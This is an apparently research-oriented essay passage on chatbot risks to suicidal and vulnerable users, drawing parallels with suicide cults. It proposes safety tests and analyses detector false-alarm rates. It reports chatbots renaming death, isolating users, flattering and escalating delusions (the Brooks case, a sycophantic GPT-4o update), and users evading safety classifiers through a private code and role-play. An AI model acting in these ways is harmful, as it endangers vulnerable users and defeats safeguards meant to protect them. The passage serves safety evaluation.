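Any current chatbot could rename death, since this takes only words. The evidence that one has done so with a suicidal user comes mainly from lawsuits. Jonathan Gavalas's family, for example, alleges that a chatbot called his death "transference". Roine and colleagues, who are literary scholars, examined extracts from several complaints against OpenAI. In two of them, they found that ChatGPT treated a young man's death as the fitting end to a story of struggle. They think the model learned this plot from its training text, which is plausible, but a close reading can't establish that.

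Researchers could test for this with a euphemism like the Solar Temple's "transit". A simulated user could begin with a vague phrase about leaving and make its meaning a little clearer in each message, while the researchers record when the model first asks what the phrase means. They shouldn't count it as harmful if the model asks plainly about suicide, because Moore and colleagues note that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients if the listener handles it sensitively.

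*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot, who invented a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for levels of danger. The app's safety classifier did not react when the user later wrote only in the code. A list of forbidden words would have missed "transit" for the same reason.

A chatbot can also present death as a way to be with it. A chatbot told the Belgian man who died in 2023 that they would live together in paradise, and *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) compares its approach to the tactics of sect leaders. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests models with simulated users at several levels of emotional dependence. At the most severe level, the user describes harm as a way to deepen the bond with the chatbot. A safe model would tell such a user plainly that dying will not bring them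 together.

### Isolation

*Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a Microsoft study (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026), defines eight risky behaviours that a detector can find in a chatbot's replies. In one, the chatbot presents itself as better than human relationships or as a substitute for them. In another, it promises to agree with the user whatever the evidence or consequences. None of the eight directly concerns death, so the list would need additions to cover the dynamics of the groups.

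*The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of how models drift away from their usual character, gives an example of isolation. A simulated or test user told Qwen 3 32B about a traumatic experience, then spoke of never talking to anyone else again. The model promised to stay, did not suggest turning to other people, and missed what may have been a reference to suicide. This single conversation was chosen as an illustration, so it shows that the behaviour is possible but not how often it happens.

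According to *Technological folie à deux* (2025), the loop in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs can also make the user more isolated, and the user may then rely on the chatbot even more.

A test for isolation should include some families who are dangerous. Without them, a model that always told teenagers to confide in their parents would score well, even though it would fail a teenager whose parents were violent. Better measures would be whether the model helps the user find at least one suitable person to confide in, and whether it makes claims about relatives that it could not have evidence for. In an extreme example, Gemini allegedly called Gavalas's father a foreign agent.

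### Missions and promises

The chatbots in the Stanford logs often told users that their ideas had grand importance. A model's response when the user starts to doubt this may be even more revealing. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent three weeks in May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Roine and colleagues report that when he questioned this, pointing out that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT compared him to Leonardo da Vinci. When he asked for practical proof, it said the discovery could break common encryption and that he must warn people. When the authorities did not respond, it told him that a security agency was probably watching him.

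Each doubt therefore led to a bigger story. Brooks stopped believing it when he asked another chatbot, Gemini, which told him he had seen how convincingly a language model could produce a false narrative. He now campaigns on the issue and probably chose which chats to make public. Researchers could test whether doubt makes a model escalate by having a simulated user express it at set points. A model that responded with bigger claims, instead of moderating them, would be dangerous.

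The evidence on escalating commitment is weaker. In the petition experiments, models told to use it did only slightly better than with most other strategies. The Gavalas complaint alleges that a model gave a series of assignments without any such instruction, but that is one disputed case. A test could list everything a model asks of a user, in order, and rate how much money, secrecy, lost contact or danger each request would involve. Researchers would have to leave the memory feature on, since a model can't hold someone to last month's promise without a record of it.

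Reminding people of their promises is often helpful. An app for people giving up alcohol may remind a user that they promised to phone a friend when they felt like drinking. Such reminders become a warning sign when the promise is to do something harmful, or when a chatbot treats a change of mind as a betrayal, as Joseph Di Mambro did.

### Rehearsals, deadlines and dissent

A chatbot can discuss a death as often as the user wants, without gathering a community for a drill. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the point at which someone moves from thinking about suicide to planning it. Its framework rates how serious the user's risk is, whether the chatbot recognises it and how the chatbot responds. It tests companion apps and general chatbots under the same conditions, which is useful because an app designed to keep people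 talking may behave differently from the model it runs on.

Plans for suicide that become more detailed while the user's reasons for living drop out of the conversation are more worrying than repeated discussion of suicide. Repetition alone is a poor warning sign, because a good counsellor may also return to the subject many times. When a user names a date, the test should record whether the chatbot tries to delay it or starts planning for it.

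At Jonestown, a crowd silenced Christine Miller, but a chatbot can remove dissent by dropping its own objections. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of their replies while the user was refusing outside help. These offers may comfort someone in distress, but several of these chatbots had stopped suggesting that the user turn to other people, so they offered their own company without an alternative.

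Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply. In about a quarter of the chatbots' messages in the logs, their own earlier messages raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold, according to the statistical model. Researchers could put a harmful reply early in a conversation and count how many turns pass before the chatbot contradicts it. A test without this early harmful reply could miss a chatbot that rarely makes the first mistake but is bad at correcting one.

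### What a chatbot lacks and what it adds

It is very unlikely that a chatbot alone could bring about anything like Jonestown or Shakahola, because it can't post armed guards, control food or hold people's passports. It also has no neighbours to watch the user and report doubts. People who stop using a chatbot keep their homes, jobs and friends, whereas many members of the groups would have lost most of these by leaving.

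However, the absence of other members only partly protects a person. Neighbours kept people at Jonestown, but one neighbour, Monica Bagby, encouraged Vernon Gosney to leave. Someone who confides only in a chatbot has no fellow member who might share their doubts.

A chatbot is also available when the user's friends are asleep, and it may remember what the user said months ago. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a guide for several professions and industries, says that memory can help a chatbot give more personal support. Memory can also carry a delusion from one conversation to the next, while the chatbot still fails to notice the growing danger. With that much memory, personal tailoring might matter more than it did in the political experiments.

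One flaw in a model can also reach millions of people. Roine and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. OpenAI attributed the problem partly to training on user feedback. No group leader has ever changed how he spoke to millions of people in a day. But a company that notices a flaw can also correct the model for everyone at once.

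Suicides caused by an AI service could be hard to notice. If a service had 800 million users and a flaw caused one extra suicide a year for every million of them, 800 more people would die each year, almost as many as on the last day of Peoples Temple. At the American suicide rate, about 112,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year anyway, so the flaw would raise the total by less than 1%. The extra deaths would be scattered across countries and dates, so no one would recognise them as a single event.

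Suicides among separate users of an AI would not be a group suicide, because the users would not belong to one group or share a plan. The withdrawal of a popular model comes closest to setting a common deadline, since every user attached to that model faces the same date. Companies therefore have good reason to prepare users for such changes and to watch for distress around those dates.

### A human leader using AI

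A leader who used AI to reach followers could combine a chatbot's availability with what the chatbot lacks. The Kenyan prosecutions give some idea of how this might work without AI. *How Mackenzie Allegedly Directed a Suicide Pact from Behind Bars* (Olage, 2026) reports investigators' claims that Paul Mackenzie gave virtual sermons from prison while associates gathered his followers.

A chatbot could do much of a leader's talking by answering every follower at any hour in the leader's style, which no human could do for a thousand people. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* warns that malicious actors could offer such a "spiritual advisor" on a large scale. In FAR.AI's persuasion tests, some models argued for almost anything when asked, so a leader might have little trouble getting one to do this.

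A leader using a chatbot seems more dangerous than a chatbot acting alone. The leader would supply the group, the date and a reason to keep the plan going, and associates could use force if persuasion failed. This is also the most plausible way a chatbot could contribute to a group suicide in the usual sense. However, no known case has involved AI in this way, and a leader would still need followers who already trusted him.

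The warning signs would be different too. An ordinary safety test examines how a model responds to a user, but here the danger would come from the instructions of whoever set up the chatbot. A test could measure whether the model hides outside information from followers when told to, and whether it still refers someone in danger to help. A company might also look for many accounts receiving the same message about the same date, but someone would have to check the content, since a church reminding its members about Easter would fit that pattern. Companies can't monitor people who run downloaded models on their own computers.

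AI could also work against such a leader. A follower with a phone could ask a different chatbot about the teaching, as Brooks did with Gemini. The leader would have to prevent this or teach followers to distrust the answer, as Marshall Applewhite taught people to distrust their friends.

### Scoring the direction of a conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that a message can look harmless even when the pattern around it is worrying. An average score can hide that pattern. Suppose a grader rates the danger of each of five replies from 0 to 4. One conversation scores 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and another scores 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Both average 2, but the chatbot's replies become safer in the first conversation and more dangerous in the second.

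Both patterns occur in practice. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) analysed 810 simulated conversations and found that, on average, concerning behaviour increased as they went on. The researchers grouped the conversations by whether the risk stayed low, rose gradually, rose early and stayed high, or rose and then fell. The mix of these groups varied by chatbot and type of user, so a model might be safe with one kind of user and deteriorate with another.

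Akpinar and colleagues found that warning signs also cluster. They applied their detector to the conversations behind DelusionEval, the test built from the Stanford logs. After a reply in which a chatbot asked the user to stay for the chatbot's own sake, the next reply was about seven times more likely than average to do the same. The detector flagged 14.9% of replies in those conversations, compared with 1.5% in a broad sample of ordinary ones. The comparison is rough because the ordinary conversations used older models. The team has not yet linked any pattern of flags to harm in users.

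Scoring has to continue across sessions, because people close one chat and open another. Moore and colleagues left memory out of DelusionEval. A better test would put a sign of danger in one session and an ambiguous request in a later one, then record whether the model connects them.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a feature meant to make this connection. A model writes short notes about serious safety concerns, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant. In OpenAI's own tests of risk spread over several conversations, safe responses increased by 39% in cases about suicide and self-harm. The company doesn't give the starting rate, so we can't tell how many responses were still unsafe. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain mistakes that could affect how ChatGPT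 treats someone in later chats.

### Talk that a detector should leave alone

People have many good reasons to talk about death, and some of what they say sounds like the language of these groups. A widow may say she looks forward to seeing her husband again. Hospice patients may talk about going home, and their families may need to plan a funeral by a certain date. A religious person may believe the body is temporary. None of this should count as a warning sign by itself.

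Lawful assisted dying is harder to distinguish from the warning signs, because it can also involve a planned date and farewell letters. In places that allow it, a chatbot can explain the rules to a terminally ill adult and suggest talking to a doctor. A chatbot that argued for assisted dying, or advised the person to hide the choice from their doctors, would be a warning sign.

Role-play can trigger false alarms, but it can also be part of a real crisis. When Akpinar and colleagues tested conversations from the companion app Replika, one of their detectors flagged over a quarter of the chatbot's replies for claiming to have a body. Most of those replies contained stage directions typical of role-play, so the detector may have counted fiction as literal claims. But some of the delusions in the Stanford logs seem to have started as fiction, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* mentions a writer,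 Django Ellenhorn, who used role-play to get around a chatbot's safeguards while he was suicidal. Testers therefore can't exempt everything that looks like a story, but they could check whether the user still treats it as one. Signs of this could include discussing the plot or moving easily to another subject.

Every test should include innocent conversations of these kinds and report the false-alarm rate for each kind separately. Because hospice patients make up a tiny share of users, a detector could regularly misjudge them and still have a low overall false-alarm rate. Mehta and colleagues warn that religious, figurative and joking statements are especially easy to misclassify. They say their classifier is not suitable for screening a population or for automatic enforcement.

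The best evidence of danger would be several warning signs worsening together. A chatbot's use of a new name for death means little by itself, but it is far more alarming if the chatbot also starts to discourage the user from contacting their sister and to help them prepare for a particular night.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a good detector would mostly flag people who are not in danger. Imagine a service with 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15% are at risk, which is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

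| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags (1,350 out of 11,335) are correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Stamatis and colleagues tested an AI detector on a random sample of 600 conversations with Ash, a mental health app. Clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six of them. The detector flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so 54.5% of its flags were right. If 0.15% of conversations were at risk instead of 1%, the same error rates would make about 15% of the flags right. Six cases are also too few to reliably estimate the share of at-risk conversations the detector catches, which could plausibly be as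 low as 54%. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

A second check would help. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and removed 90% of the wrong ones, 1,215 correct flags and about 999 wrong ones would remain, so 55% of the remaining flags would be correct. But the service would miss another 135 people who were at risk. The second check would probably do worse than this if it were another AI model reading the same text, because both models might misclassify the same passages.

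### What to do with a flag

If only 12% of flags are right, a company's response should do little harm to the people flagged by mistake. The chatbot could ask plainly whether the user is thinking about suicide, step out of any role-play and bring up someone the user trusts. A grieving person might find the question unnecessary, but could answer it and move on. Sending the police to 11,335 homes to reach 1,350 people would frighten thousands of others and might put some in danger. The detector also misses 150 people at risk, so the chatbot's ordinary replies need to be safe even when the detector hasn't flagged anything.

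Stronger action requires better evidence, and usually a human reviewer, which is expensive at ChatGPT's scale. With 800 million weekly users and the rates in the example, the detector would flag about 9 million people a week. If each case took five minutes to review, the company would need almost 19,000 full-time reviewers. It could wait for repeated flags on the same account, such as the 38 alleged in the Gavalas case, but a novelist writing about suicide might be falsely flagged every day.

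OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more gradual response. An adult user can choose a contact for OpenAI to notify if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. When the automated system detects a concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to them. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message that gives the general reason but no part of the chat.

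This gives users some control and limits the harm of a false alarm. But it depends on people choosing a contact beforehand, and someone who has come to see relatives as enemies may never choose one. A member of a closed group might choose another member, or even the leader, so reviewers should not assume that notifying the contact has made the user safe.

Review also reduces privacy. *AI and Suicide Prevention* notes that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, but preventing suicide often means sharing information. Current chatbots generally lack protections equivalent to those in American medical privacy law. Scoring across sessions reduces privacy further because a company has to keep some record of what people said earlier.

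Akpinar and colleagues propose to limit this by scoring only the chatbot's replies, encrypting the results and deleting them when the company no longer needs them. The replies can still reveal what users said, because chatbots often repeat it. The team also says that nobody should use the scores to judge individual users. The scores are much better suited to checking a model, since a company can compare two versions without identifying anyone, and many of the false alarms will affect both versions alike.

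Using flags to find individuals carries further risks. Mehta and colleagues warn that similar methods could help someone profile vulnerable users or keep them in harmful conversations longer. People who fear that a chatbot will report them may also stop mentioning suicide or switch to a private code, which would make them harder to help.
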